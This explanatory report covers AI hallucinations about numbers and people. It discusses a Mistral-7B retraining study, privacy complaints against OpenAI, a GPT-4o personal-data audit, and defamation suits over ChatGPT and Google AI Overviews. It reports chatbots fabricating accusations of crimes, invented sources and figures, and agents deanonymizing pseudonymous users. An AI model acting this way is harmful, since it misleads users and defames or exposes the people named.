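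The researchers compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model that is several years old. They left the first unchanged, trained the second further on 1,000 examples of financial writing, and trained the third on those examples plus 2,500 more, which included questions about finance and calculations. They then used software to look for unsupported quantities at three levels, from easiest to hardest to detect.

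| Level | Example | Original | Trained on financial writing | Also trained on questions and calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Amounts without a currency | "3.3 billion" | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
| Implied quantities and trends | "revenue increased" | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

The percentages are shares of summaries that the software flagged. (The abstract gives 98% for the third model's currency amounts, but the results tables give 90.8%.)

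The bottom row can't be used to compare how often the three models invented trends, because the software that counted them was unreliable. It searched for phrases such as "remained stable" and often flagged them even when the original text contained the same claim. The original model has the highest rate in the row, but Li and Liu checked a sample of the flagged summaries by hand and concluded that its true rate was close to zero. They don't give corrected rates for the other two models.

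The first two rows have problems too. The software sometimes flagged amounts that the original model had copied correctly from company reports. It could also count the same amount at both levels, since "USD 3.3 billion" contains "3.3 billion". Yet it found no amounts of the second kind in summaries of texts without quantities, even though the retrained models invented currency amounts there nearly every time. This makes the second level hard to interpret.

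The cleanest comparison counts only currency amounts in summaries of texts that contained no quantities. The original model invented an amount in 0.8% of these summaries, the second model in 96.7% and the third in 90.0%.

Both retrained models had picked up stock phrases. The words "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the second model's summaries and 80% of the third's, whatever the text was about. Half of the third model's summaries contained the amount "USD 1011 million", but the original model produced neither phrase.

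Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this. A fourth version, trained only on calculations, got 16 of 50 financial sums right to within 1%, while the original got none. But adding questions and calculations to the training made invented amounts more common. To check whether more training alone caused the increase, Li and Liu trained another version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. It invented currency amounts in 64.6% of its summaries, 26 percentage points fewer than the third model, but it also tended to repeat one sentence, which left less text where it could invent amounts.

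These results show that a model can learn what a financial summary usually contains and then include it whether or not it appears in the document. They are weak evidence of how often a leading chatbot invents amounts, because the model was small and the researchers had retrained it on narrow data.

### How a sourced claim goes wrong

**The figure belongs to another year or another row.** An AI Overview in the study by Xu and colleagues gave 10:30 p.m. as the expected end of the 2026 Oscars ceremony. One of the cited pages gave that time for the 2025 ceremony. The checker classed the claim as one that the sources supported in vaguer terms, partly because another page gave the usual length of the show. Software that only looked for "10:30 p.m." on the cited pages would also have passed the claim. The same error can happen with a table, where figures for different companies are in adjacent rows.

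**The scale or unit changes.** In one of Li and Liu's examples, a company's growth of 142% became 11–14% in the summary. The smaller figures were among the model's stock phrases, not the result of a slipped decimal point. A mix-up of units would be harder to spot, because the digits would match the source. If a page gave a river's flow as 900 cubic feet per second and the answer said 900 cubic metres per second, the flow would be about 35 times too high.

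**A model can merge two people with the same name.** Suppose a second Maren Oduvald once ran a bakery in Bergen that went bankrupt. A search for the name returns pages about both women, and the model writes that the hydrologist's business failed. Each claim in the answer has a page that seems to support it, so a checker that takes the claims one at a time may find nothing wrong. In FactNet, GPT-4o often confused people with similar names when it answered from memory, and search results that mix two people can lead to the same mistake.

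**The model reverses the roles.** The UK was about to ban the sale and supply of disposable vapes, but Gemini told the BBC that buying them would be illegal. The same mistake about a named person could be far more damaging. A court reporter's name may appear on dozens of pages about murder trials, close to words such as "killed" and "convicted". A model that misread the connection could describe the reporter as the murderer and cite the reporter's own articles as evidence.

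**Some links in AI answers don't support the claim, and others lead to pages that never existed.** One of ChatGPT's outdated answers about the pope linked to a Wikipedia article about Yle, the Finnish broadcaster that had asked the question. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK found invented links to pages on its own site, and worried that readers would think it had quietly deleted articles on controversial subjects.

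A claim that is missing from the cited page is the easiest of these failures to find, since anyone who reads the page will notice. In the other cases, the number or name may well be on the page, but the answer connects it to the wrong thing. The rates of unsupported claims in AI Overviews could therefore leave out some of the errors that matter most to the people involved.

### Are numbers and names sourced worse?

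None of these studies compares how well sources support dates, quantities, names and general statements. FACTS Search has no published breakdown by type of answer, and the news audit rated whole answers. Xu and colleagues divided their claims by topic and found support highest for health (95%) and politics (94%), which are both full of figures and names. Sorting their 98,020 claims by type instead would come closest to showing whether support differs between them.

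Two studies of AI Overviews found different rates of support, but the gap may not be due to the type of claim. Oumi used questions from SimpleQA, where most answers are dates, names or numbers, and found support for 67% of the claims. Xu and colleagues looked at popular searches of all kinds and found support for 89%. However, Oumi checked short passages while Xu and colleagues checked whole pages, and that difference alone could produce a gap like this.

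The results for quotations offer at most a hint about which kinds of claim are wrong most often. Journalists found significant faults in the quotations of 12% of the answers that had any, and accuracy faults of any kind, including misquotation, in 20% of all answers. An answer usually makes many claims but quotes only a few people, so a single quotation may have been more likely to be wrong than any other single claim. But a quotation also has to meet a stricter standard. Without the quotation marks, Perplexity's "drastic pay reductions" would have been a fair summary of what Sharon Graham said.

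## A wrong birth date and a false murder: the European privacy complaints against ChatGPT

European data protection law requires companies to keep the personal data they handle accurate. The Vienna privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI under that rule, one over a wrong birth date and one over an invented murder.

### A birthday that OpenAI would not correct

On 29 April 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Fortune (2024) reported that this was Max Schrems, noyb's founder. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), ChatGPT repeatedly got his birthday wrong instead of replying that it didn't have the information.

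Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date, and OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct it. It could filter ChatGPT's answers to certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him. noyb also complained that OpenAI had not disclosed what data it processed about Schrems or where the data came from.

The birth date case tests whether OpenAI can correct even one plain fact about a person who can prove the correct date, though a wrong birth date seldom does much harm.

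### A murder that never happened

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian with three sons and no public profile, and nobody has ever accused him of a crime. He asked ChatGPT who he was. The complaint that noyb (2025) sent to the Norwegian authority on 20 March 2025 quotes the answer in full. These are some of its claims:

| Claim | Type | True? |
|---|---|---|
| He is from Trondheim | place | yes |
| He has three sons | quantity | yes |
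| Two of the boys died in December 2020 | date | no |
| They were 7 and 10 years old | quantity | no, but the age gap is close to the real one |
| He murdered them and tried to murder the third | relation | no |
| A court sentenced him to 21 years in prison | quantity | no |

The exact ages, date and prison sentence make the story read like a summary of news reports. Holmen said he was most scared that someone could read it and believe it. The complaint doesn't allege that anyone else did, which would matter in a defamation suit. It also concerns a single conversation, so it can't show how often ChatGPT gave this answer.

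ChatGPT may have learned the true details about Holmen's family from its training data, but it could also have got them right by chance. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, so a model guessing from a Norwegian name could easily pick it, and having three sons is not unusual. An invented life story is also less likely to make the news if every detail is wrong.

### What the law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies across the EU and in Norway. It covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. If Maren Oduvald were real, she could rely on several of its provisions:

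| Provision | What it requires | Oduvald's use for it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy principle, Article 5(1)(d) | the company takes every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay | to complain about a wrong birth date |
| Access, Article 15 | the company gives her a copy of her data and any available information about its source | to find out where the date came from |
| Rectification, Article 16 | the company corrects inaccurate data | to have the right date put in its place |
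| Erasure, Article 17 | the company deletes her data if certain conditions apply | to have the date removed |

All of this depends on the false claim being personal data. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that an invented statement about a real person is not always personal data, and that it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. A user who asks for a crime story starring a neighbour presumably knows that the result is fiction. Holmen asked a factual question and got what looked like a factual answer, so the false claim about him seems to count as personal data under this test.

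It is harder to decide whether the model itself contains personal data. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) argues that it can. Under this argument, a learned link between a person, a property and a value is personal data if someone could extract it by reasonably likely means, even though the model stores no document stating it. A wrong birth date that the model gives consistently might meet this definition, but one that changes every time someone asks probably would not, because there is no single link to extract.

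PPC Land (2026) reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous data, so a developer can't avoid the law just by pointing out that its model consists of numbers.

### Is a warning enough?

OpenAI warns in its terms that, because machine learning is probabilistic, some answers may not accurately reflect real people, places or facts. ChatGPT also displays a notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. When Schrems complained that ChatGPT had his birth date wrong, OpenAI replied that "factual accuracy in large language models remains an area of active research".

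The best argument for this position is that the accuracy principle requires only "reasonable" steps, and that how accurate data must be depends on what a company uses it for. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT generates text and is not a register of facts about people, and that a warning is a reasonable step when nobody knows how to remove every error.

noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) rejects this. One of its lawyers, Kleanthi Sardeli, argues that a company can't get out of a legal duty by announcing that it doesn't comply with it. In the birthday case another of its lawyers, Maartje de Graaf, went further and argued that a system that can't produce accurate results about individuals shouldn't produce data about them at all.

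OpenAI's own researchers have weakened the defence that ChatGPT's errors come from its probabilistic design. Kalai and colleagues showed why a base model will make up birthdays, but also that a finished product can avoid this by replying "I don't know". The design therefore explains why ChatGPT didn't know Schrems' birthday, but not why OpenAI let it answer anyway. In 2024, however, the company had no reliable way to make ChatGPT decline only the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

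Canadian regulators have ruled on a similar question. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) sets out what the federal commissioner and three provincial regulators found when they examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia commissioners concluded that OpenAI had broken their accuracy rules. (Quebec's regulator made no finding on accuracy because its law differs.)

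The commissioners gave several reasons. OpenAI had tested its models' accuracy on subjects such as mathematics and history, but never on information about individuals in general. Its warnings were not prominent enough and didn't consistently tell users to verify facts. Users also had no reliable way to verify them, because GPT-3.5 gave no sources and GPT-4 gave sources only sometimes.

The commissioners found these particular warnings inadequate, but clearer warnings, published error rates and links to sources might be enough. noyb goes further and thinks no disclaimer can be enough. OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but promised further changes, and the federal commissioner declared the matter conditionally resolved.

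### Still waiting for Dublin

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule, a company deals mainly with the regulator of the EU country where it has its main establishment, which for OpenAI is Ireland. noyb tried to keep the Holmen case in Norway by complaining against OpenAI OpCo, an American company in the group. noyb argued that OpenAI made the decisions about the model in San Francisco. OpenAI had opened its Dublin office only in September 2023, and most of the 22 employees noyb found there on LinkedIn worked in sales or customer support.

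Both complaints ended up with the Irish regulator anyway. In the birthday case, the Austrian authority first tried to get the two sides to settle. OpenAI replied to Schrems's access request in June 2024, but noyb considered the reply incomplete. The Irish regulator passed the complaint to one of its complaint-handling units in January 2025, and noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed it as pending in December 2025.

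The Irish regulator had taken over the Holmen complaint by the end of June 2025. In late November 2026, 20 months after filing it, noyb also still listed it as pending, so the regulator has not yet decided whether the false murder claim broke the accuracy principle.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission may never have to rule on the law. Its *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes another complaint against OpenAI that it closed without a legal finding. The complainant had asked for a copy of all the personal data that OpenAI had used to train its models. After the regulator stepped in, OpenAI sent the personal data it held and more information about how it trained its models. The complainant objected that OpenAI's system still didn't make the data easy to access.

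OpenAI replied that it had no index of its training data by person, so it could search only for something specific, such as an email address. It had found no trace of the complainant's email address. It promised to filter the complainant's verified personal data out of future training. The Data Protection Commission asked the complainant to get in touch if this was not good enough, heard nothing more, and treated the matter as settled 19 months after the original complaint.

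### Why a model is hard to correct

A company can correct a birth date in a customer database by changing one field, but a language model has no such field. OpenAI explained to the Canadian regulators that training repeatedly adjusts billions of weights, the numbers that determine a model's output, and that the model doesn't keep copies of its training text. The weights that help produce Oduvald's birth date also help produce other people's birthdays and sentences about flooding, so changing them to fix one answer can make other answers worse.

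Invented claims are even harder to remove, because there may be no source to delete. Probably no web page ever accused Holmen of murder, and ChatGPT probably assembled the story from patterns in real crime reports. Deleting every page about him from the training data wouldn't remove those patterns. It could even lead to more false claims about him, because the model would have less information to draw on, unless it was also trained to abstain.

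Researchers are working on machine unlearning and model editing, which aim to remove or change single facts in a trained model. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, note that these methods still work poorly at scale and can't guarantee that the information is gone. It may also come back after further training, or when a user gets round the model's safeguards. Staufer points out that the first step is to find out what the model has memorised about the person.

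In practice, therefore, developers mostly work around the weights:

| Measure | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking an output | users no longer see the detail | the model can still generate it internally |
| Filtering future training data | later models don't learn from the filtered text | the current model |
| Web search | the model can answer from current pages | the weights, which may still produce errors if the search finds nothing |
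| Unlearning or editing | the weights | no guarantee that the detail is gone |

A central dispute in both complaints is whether blocking false information is enough or whether it must be removed. noyb argues that the GDPR applies to data inside a company's systems as much as to data it shows to others, so a hidden falsehood is still a violation. This argument holds only if the model contains personal data, because otherwise there is nothing left to correct once a block works.

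OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it can now block a single detail about a public figure and leave the rest of the answer intact, which it had said it couldn't do when Schrems complained. But blocking a wrong birthday doesn't supply the right one. If the model's guesses vary, as DeepSeek-V3's did for Adam Kalai, blocking one wrong date also leaves hundreds of others, so the filter would have to catch every date the model gives as that person's birthday.

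OpenAI acts on a request only if it can verify that the information belongs uniquely to the person asking. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners considered this a gap, because people with common names may never be able to prove it. But the company has reason to be careful, because a cruder filter that blocked the name "Maren Oduvald" altogether would prevent answers about both the hydrologist and the baker who share it.

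### True, but nobody's business

Both complaints are about false claims, but a chatbot can also harm people with accurate ones. Oduvald could not rely on the accuracy principle if ChatGPT gave her correct home address to a stranger. She would have to ask for erasure, object to the processing, or argue that OpenAI had no legal ground for using the address.

Error rates don't measure this harm. A test like SimpleQA would count the address as a correct answer and give a model no credit for declining to provide it.

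In *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) studied how much a model can correctly state about ordinary people from their names. They built a tool that lets people test this themselves, and 303 adults from 19 EU countries used it with GPT-4o. Participants entered their full names and chose from 50 characteristics, such as eye colour, occupation and date of birth.

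For each characteristic, the tool sent GPT-4o unfinished sentences, such as "Maren Oduvald lives in Tr", and asked it to complete the last word. One sentence ended with the first two letters of the true answer, and 20 others ended with random pairs of letters. The tool repeated this with up to five wordings, then ranked the model's answers by how often they came up and the probability the model assigned them.

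GPT-4o reached an accuracy of at least 60% on 11 of the 50 characteristics. These are the five highest figures that Staufer and colleagues report:

| Characteristic | Correct |
|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 94.4% |
| Sexual orientation | 82.9% |
| Native language | 77.8% |
| Eye colour | 74.3% |
| Hair colour | 74.1% |

Across all the characteristics that people chose, the average was 45%, so more than half of the answers were wrong.

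The high figures are less alarming than they look, because a first name usually indicates a person's gender and a surname often suggests their language. Answering "heterosexual" for everyone would probably score about as well as GPT-4o did on sexual orientation. Participants who thought their names revealed their national or cultural background got accurate answers 50.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the rest, which suggests that much of the apparent knowledge came from the name.

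Staufer and Morehouse reply that the model did well even on less common traits, such as blue eyes. But their comparison is with the whole world, where brown is the most common eye colour, and their participants all lived in the EU, where blue eyes are much more common. The method may also have helped the model, because an eye colour that starts with "bl" is probably blue, and one of the 21 letter pairs always came from the right answer. The tool compared its results with those for an unnamed person, which should remove some of this advantage but perhaps not all.

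Staufer and colleagues accept that researchers can't tell from a correct answer whether the model memorised a fact, inferred it from clues or guessed what is most common. The difference may not matter to someone who has not come out to their family, because a correct guess about their sexual orientation reveals as much as a leaked record if the reader believes it. A wrong guess creates a false claim about the same sensitive subject.

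The participants considered 87% of the outputs no violation of their privacy, but 72% of the participants still wanted to be able to erase or correct what the model produced about them. The study provides little evidence about the most sensitive facts, because fewer than 3% of the people who used the tool chose to test their phone number or medical conditions. In a separate survey of 155 people, those two and home addresses caused the most concern.

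### Better search finds more of both

Web search seems to have ended the false story about Holmen. ChatGPT now looks people up online when someone asks who they are, and noyb reports that it no longer calls him a murderer. DLN News (2025) reports that a couple of further searches for his name still produced other false claims, though none about killing his children. OpenAI also uses search to handle correction requests, by steering the model to find current pages about the person and answer from them.

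This works well for Schrems, whose birthday is easy to find, but less clearly for a private individual. Suppose a user asks when Oduvald was born, and a quick search finds nothing. The model could decline to answer or search harder. It might find a sailing club's newsletter congratulating a Maren Oduvald on her 50th birthday, then compare employers, relatives and addresses to make sure this is the hydrologist and not the baker. Its answer would be more likely to be right, but the model would have compiled a small file on her in the process.

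Current models can do this kind of work cheaply. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to identify people from descriptions based on their pseudonymous posts. The researchers had removed names, account handles and personal links, but kept details such as institutions, interests and demographics. The agents searched the web and compared sources, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. An agent that can identify someone who has hidden their name could presumably also find out a good deal about someone whose name it already has.

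More searching therefore reduces false claims but may expose more personal details. Masking personal details in the training data, as OpenAI says it now does for names and phone numbers, has the opposite effect, because the model can reveal less but may make more mistakes if it answers anyway. Declining to answer avoids both harms but doesn't help someone with a good reason to ask, such as an old colleague organising a birthday party.

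OpenAI told the Canadian regulators in May 2026 that it would test one rule of this kind within six months. Under the rule, its models would refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' young relatives who are not public figures themselves, even if a current web page gave the correct answer.

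## Defamation suits: Walters, Starbuck, Keene and the Munich ruling

A privacy regulator can order a company to correct a false claim, but people who want compensation for a damaged reputation usually have to sue for defamation. Mark Walters, Robby Starbuck and James Keene sued in the United States, and two publishers went to court in Germany. None of the rulings in these four cases awarded damages.

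### What a plaintiff has to prove

Suppose a chatbot falsely states that Maren Oduvald lost her post for falsifying flood data. To win a defamation suit in the United States, she would generally have to prove four things:

| Element | What it means | Evidence she might have |
|---|---|---|
| False statement of fact | readers would take it as a factual claim about her, and it would harm her reputation | records showing that she left voluntarily |
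| Publication | someone other than Oduvald received the statement | a colleague who read the answer |
| Fault | the company was at least negligent, meaning it took less care than it should have | a complaint that the company ignored |
| Damage | the statement harmed her | a cancelled contract |

A wrong birth date would normally fail the first test because it doesn't harm anyone's reputation. Arve Hjalmar Holmen might have had trouble proving publication, since his complaint about ChatGPT doesn't mention anyone else reading the output.

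Public figures also have to prove "actual malice", a standard the US Supreme Court set in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The term means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it has little to do with spite. The rule protects journalists and others who make honest mistakes about people in public life.

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court judge explained that if the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind. An editor reads a newspaper article before it goes to print, but nobody at an AI company reads a chatbot's answer before the user does, so it is much harder to say whose knowledge counts. It can't be the chatbot's, because actual malice concerns the company and not its AI, as the law professor Eugene Volokh pointed out in Reason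 (2025).

OpenAI beat Walters on summary judgment, a decision without a trial that either side can request after they have exchanged evidence in discovery. Starbuck and Keene have only survived motions to dismiss, which come earlier. In ruling on such a motion, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they could amount to a valid claim, so no court has yet tested what Starbuck and Keene allege.

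### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT replied that the radio host Mark Walters had been "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the group. It also invented a legal complaint that named Walters as the defendant.

Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host* reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case because Riehl had misused ChatGPT despite repeated warnings, and because ChatGPT was a tool, not a publisher. Judge Tracie Cason refused in a one-page order that gave no detailed reasons. A later filing in the Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025) dates the order to 11 January 2024. Volokh presumed, in Reason's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*, that she agreed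 with much of Walters's argument.

On 19 May 2025, after discovery, Cason ruled for OpenAI. *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) identifies three grounds for the ruling, each sufficient on its own to defeat the claim.

One reason for the ruling was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the accusation as fact. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes the order at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes gave "flat-out fictional responses", and he had seen several warnings about errors. The lawsuit was also too recent to be in the model's training data. Riehl sat on the foundation's board, so he was unusually well placed to spot a false story about it, and he knew within 90 minutes that this one was invented.

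Walters also failed to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that the model would make things up. Cason replied that under such a rule OpenAI would be liable for every mistake, however much care it took. Walters had no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, which he needed to prove negligence.

As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that this is harder to prove than negligence, so a plaintiff who can't show negligence can't show actual malice either. OpenAI's expert witness called the company's efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading", and Walters didn't challenge the evidence.

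Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage. He couldn't get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

Goldman considers the suit so weak that the ruling offers only limited guidance. He notes that if warnings like OpenAI's are enough to defeat a claim, there is no point in bringing such suits. He also sees a problem in judging OpenAI by industry practice, because a company of its size largely sets that practice.

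A case would be much harder to decide if the plaintiff's customers had believed the false answer. Daily Journal's *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights* describes one such suit, in which the company Wolf River claims $110 million to $210 million from Google, partly for cancelled contracts.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and activist, sued Google in Delaware on 22 October 2025. He listed 22 false statements that he says Google's AI tools made about him between 14 August and 17 October that year. These are some of them:

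| Date | Alleged statement |
|---|---|
| 14 August | at least eight women had accused him of sexual misconduct, harassment or assault |
| 19 August | he had a conviction for violating a restraining order |
| 9 October | he had a conviction for assault from 2001 |
| 17 October | he had shot a man in the leg with a 9mm handgun |

Starbuck alleges that the tools invented all of this, including their sources, and Google doesn't argue that any of it is true.

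Brittain (2025) reported in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* that Google argued Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them "hallucinate" and hadn't named anyone they had misled. Starbuck's lawyer called this "victim blaming".

Judge Adams rejected all of Google's motion to dismiss on 24 July 2026. Google had accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that AI output can be defamatory, so she didn't have to decide that question.

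To show that others had received the statements, Starbuck mentioned his children, his colleagues and two people who approached him in 2025. One asked whether the assault allegations were true, and the other believed he had taken part in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Starbuck didn't identify either of them.

He also relied on an answer from Google's AI that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him. Google objected that Starbuck couldn't accuse the AI of constantly making things up and then ask the court to believe this figure. But Adams had to draw reasonable inferences in Starbuck's favour at this stage, and she thought it at least possible that the AI kept track of its users and had counted them correctly.

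The figure is probably worthless as evidence. A language model doesn't normally have access to other people's conversations, and its training data couldn't contain a count of conversations that happened later. The model most likely made up the number, much as it might make up the number of papers Oduvald has published. Yet Adams used the figure to link the 22 statements to readers other than Starbuck.

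Discovery could provide a real answer if Google kept records. Otherwise, much may depend on the two people who approached Starbuck, and his lawyer conceded at the hearing that identifying them was "probably our problem".

Starbuck's most unusual argument is that the AI revealed what its makers intended. He alleges that it admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google replied that manipulative prompts had produced this answer. Adams called the theory sensational but refused to disregard it before discovery. She thought the AI might be able to examine its own programming and report accurately on it. Claims Journal (2026) noted that she otherwise left the case's most novel questions open.

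This was generous to Starbuck even by the standards of Delaware, where a suit can go ahead if success is merely possible, a slightly lower bar than in federal court. Models can learn some things about themselves from training, but nothing suggests this one had any record of why Google's engineers built it as they did. A user who keeps asking a chatbot about political bias may also get a confession because it fits the conversation. Internal emails and training records would be far better evidence of what Google intended.

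Google also argued that Starbuck hadn't shown any damage, which it said he had to do under the law of Tennessee, where he lives. Adams found that emotional distress was enough. Starbuck said he feared an attack on himself or his family because of the false accusations, and he had already received death threats.

### Keene v. Google

James Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he worked for the FBI as a prison informant and helped gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. His memoir about this became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

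According to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews made several false statements about him between 24 May and 27 June 2025. The statements were that he was serving life without parole for "multiple convictions", that the sentence was for murdering three women, and that he was in prison in Butner, North Carolina. The users had searched for "Jimmy Keene net worth" or "Is Jimmy Keene still alive". Every Overview cited a Wikipedia page that contained none of these claims.

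The model most likely confused the informant with Hall, the man he informed on, who is serving a life sentence. This resembles the earlier example in which a model mistakes a court reporter for a murderer. Reason (2026) describes a different kind of confusion in another American suit, *Battle v. Microsoft*, where the plaintiff alleges that an AI merged documents about two people with similar names.

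On 14 September 2026, federal judge Thomas Durkin allowed Keene's suit to continue over the statements about a life sentence, but not over a further statement that Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking", perhaps because this was close to the crime Keene had admitted.

Keene filed an amended complaint a month later. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that an Overview again placed him in prison in Butner on 15 June 2026, more than a year after he first complained to Google. He alleges that other Overviews called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and, on 27 September, about two weeks after Durkin's ruling, a "former drug-dealing kingpin".

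The complaint gives the amount at stake as at least $2,500,000 on the first page and as "$250.000.000" further on. If the full stops should be commas, the second figure is 100 times the first.

### The Munich ruling

Under German law, a court can order someone to stop repeating a false statement without proof that they were at fault. Two medium-sized Munich publishers asked for such an order against Google after AI Overviews linked them to fraud.

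UTS (2026) explains that Google's autocomplete suggested adding "scam" to a search for the publishers. Users who accepted the suggestion got an Overview that associated the publishers with scams and subscription traps. It cited a law firm's warning, but the warning was about another company. Bonk reports that one Overview opened by confirming that the publisher was "known for dubious business practices", then listed warning signs and gave advice.

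The Munich Regional Court I granted an interim injunction on 28 May 2026. The judgment, LG München I (2026), prohibits Google from claiming, among other things, that one of the publishers tricks customers into subscriptions, demands money from people who have already paid and keeps changing its name. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court rejected part of the publishers' application, and *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* reports that the publishers must pay 20% of the costs between them.

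The most important question was whether Google had made these statements itself. German courts had generally treated search results as other people's content, which a search engine had to act on only after someone pointed out an obvious violation. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains why the court treated AI Overviews differently. Google's AI writes them rather than copying them from websites, and in this case they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources. If they had counted as ordinary search results, the publishers would also have had nobody to sue, since no website had made the accusations.

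In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the false claims ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. That theory may not apply to every Overview. If an Overview accurately repeated a newspaper's false accusation, for example, the victim could still sue the newspaper.

Other German courts have approached AI Overviews differently. Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected a perfume maker's complaint about summaries that compared its products with cheap imitations. The court reasoned that Google merely created the technical conditions for presenting other people's content (quoted in Beckmann, 2026). But this was a trademark case, so the court was deciding whether Google had used the brand names in its own commercial communication, not whether it had made a false statement.

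PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit* describes an earlier case in Frankfurt. The judges found an Overview about a surgical procedure "ultimately not false" when read in full, but they thought Google might be liable for a false one.

Google said it would appeal the Munich ruling, and MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported the challenge in mid-June. No court seems to have ruled on it by early December. A private individual falsely accused of fraud would probably have at least as good a case as the publishers, but the Munich court has ruled only on claims by companies.

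### Warnings and links

OpenAI's warnings helped it against Walters because the only reader of the false claim had seen them and knew from experience that they were justified. It isn't clear what warnings, if any, readers of the claims about Starbuck and Keene saw. Google asked Adams to take its warnings into account, but she declined because she couldn't tell how prominent they were, what they said or which users had seen them.

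In Keene's case, Google says that all AI Overviews carry a notice that they "may include mistakes". Mealey's (2026) reports Google's argument that ordinary users would therefore not take an Overview as fact. Keene replies that his lawyer saw no such notice in test searches. Durkin left this dispute for later and analysed the statements as if there had been no warning.

But Durkin also explained why *Walters* was a poor comparison. Riehl had asked a chatbot to write something for him, and it had even told him that it couldn't provide what he wanted. Someone who looks up Jimmy Keene on Google is "seeking factual information, not AI work product", and Google promises users reliable information. Durkin didn't accept that a link to a correct source solves the problem, because a citation suggests that the Overview merely summarises the page, so many users will see no reason to open it.

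The Munich court gave even less weight to warnings. According to ASIS International, it held that telling users to verify an answer didn't protect Google from liability, and it rejected the argument that people know not to trust AI blindly. The links didn't protect Google either, because the linked pages didn't support the accusations.

A note beside the claim that Keene received a life sentence, saying that the Wikipedia page doesn't mention one, would help readers more than a general notice. But if Google's software could add such a note, it could also leave the claim out.

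### After a complaint

In American law, a complaint can help prove actual malice because the company then knows about the false statement. When Starbuck sued, Volokh wrote that Starbuck might be able to prove actual malice if Google had kept publishing the statements after its executives and lawyers knew they were false.

Starbuck says he first complained publicly in December 2023, when Google's chatbot Bard linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee wrote to him about it, but told him two months later that she had been unable to help and had resigned. He sent letters to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, just before the first of the 22 statements in his suit.

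Adams hadn't seen these letters. She thought it possible that they listed the same false statements, that they reached the people responsible for the AI's output, and that those people could have acted but did nothing. Starbuck will eventually have to prove something like this.

That could be difficult if the AI made up new accusations each time, because a company wouldn't know from a complaint about one crime that its chatbot would invent another. In Starbuck's list, the shooting accusation is dated two months after his second letter. Google might have guarded against it by blocking all unsourced claims that he had committed a crime, but its failure to do so looks more like carelessness than knowledge of a particular falsehood.

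Keene's allegations fit the actual malice rule better. He says he complained three times and Google apologised each time, but a year later an Overview again falsely said he had received a life sentence. A repeated claim like this is also easier to block than one that changes each time.

Under the Munich court's approach, liability depends less on whether anyone has complained, because a company that has made a false statement itself is normally responsible from the start. This is better for people like Holmen, who may not know what others read about them in a chatbot's answers.

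### Failing to check

None of the three American rulings requires a company to check claims about people before it shows them. A public figure can't normally prove actual malice just by showing that the defendant didn't investigate. The defendant must at least have had serious doubts about whether the statement was true.

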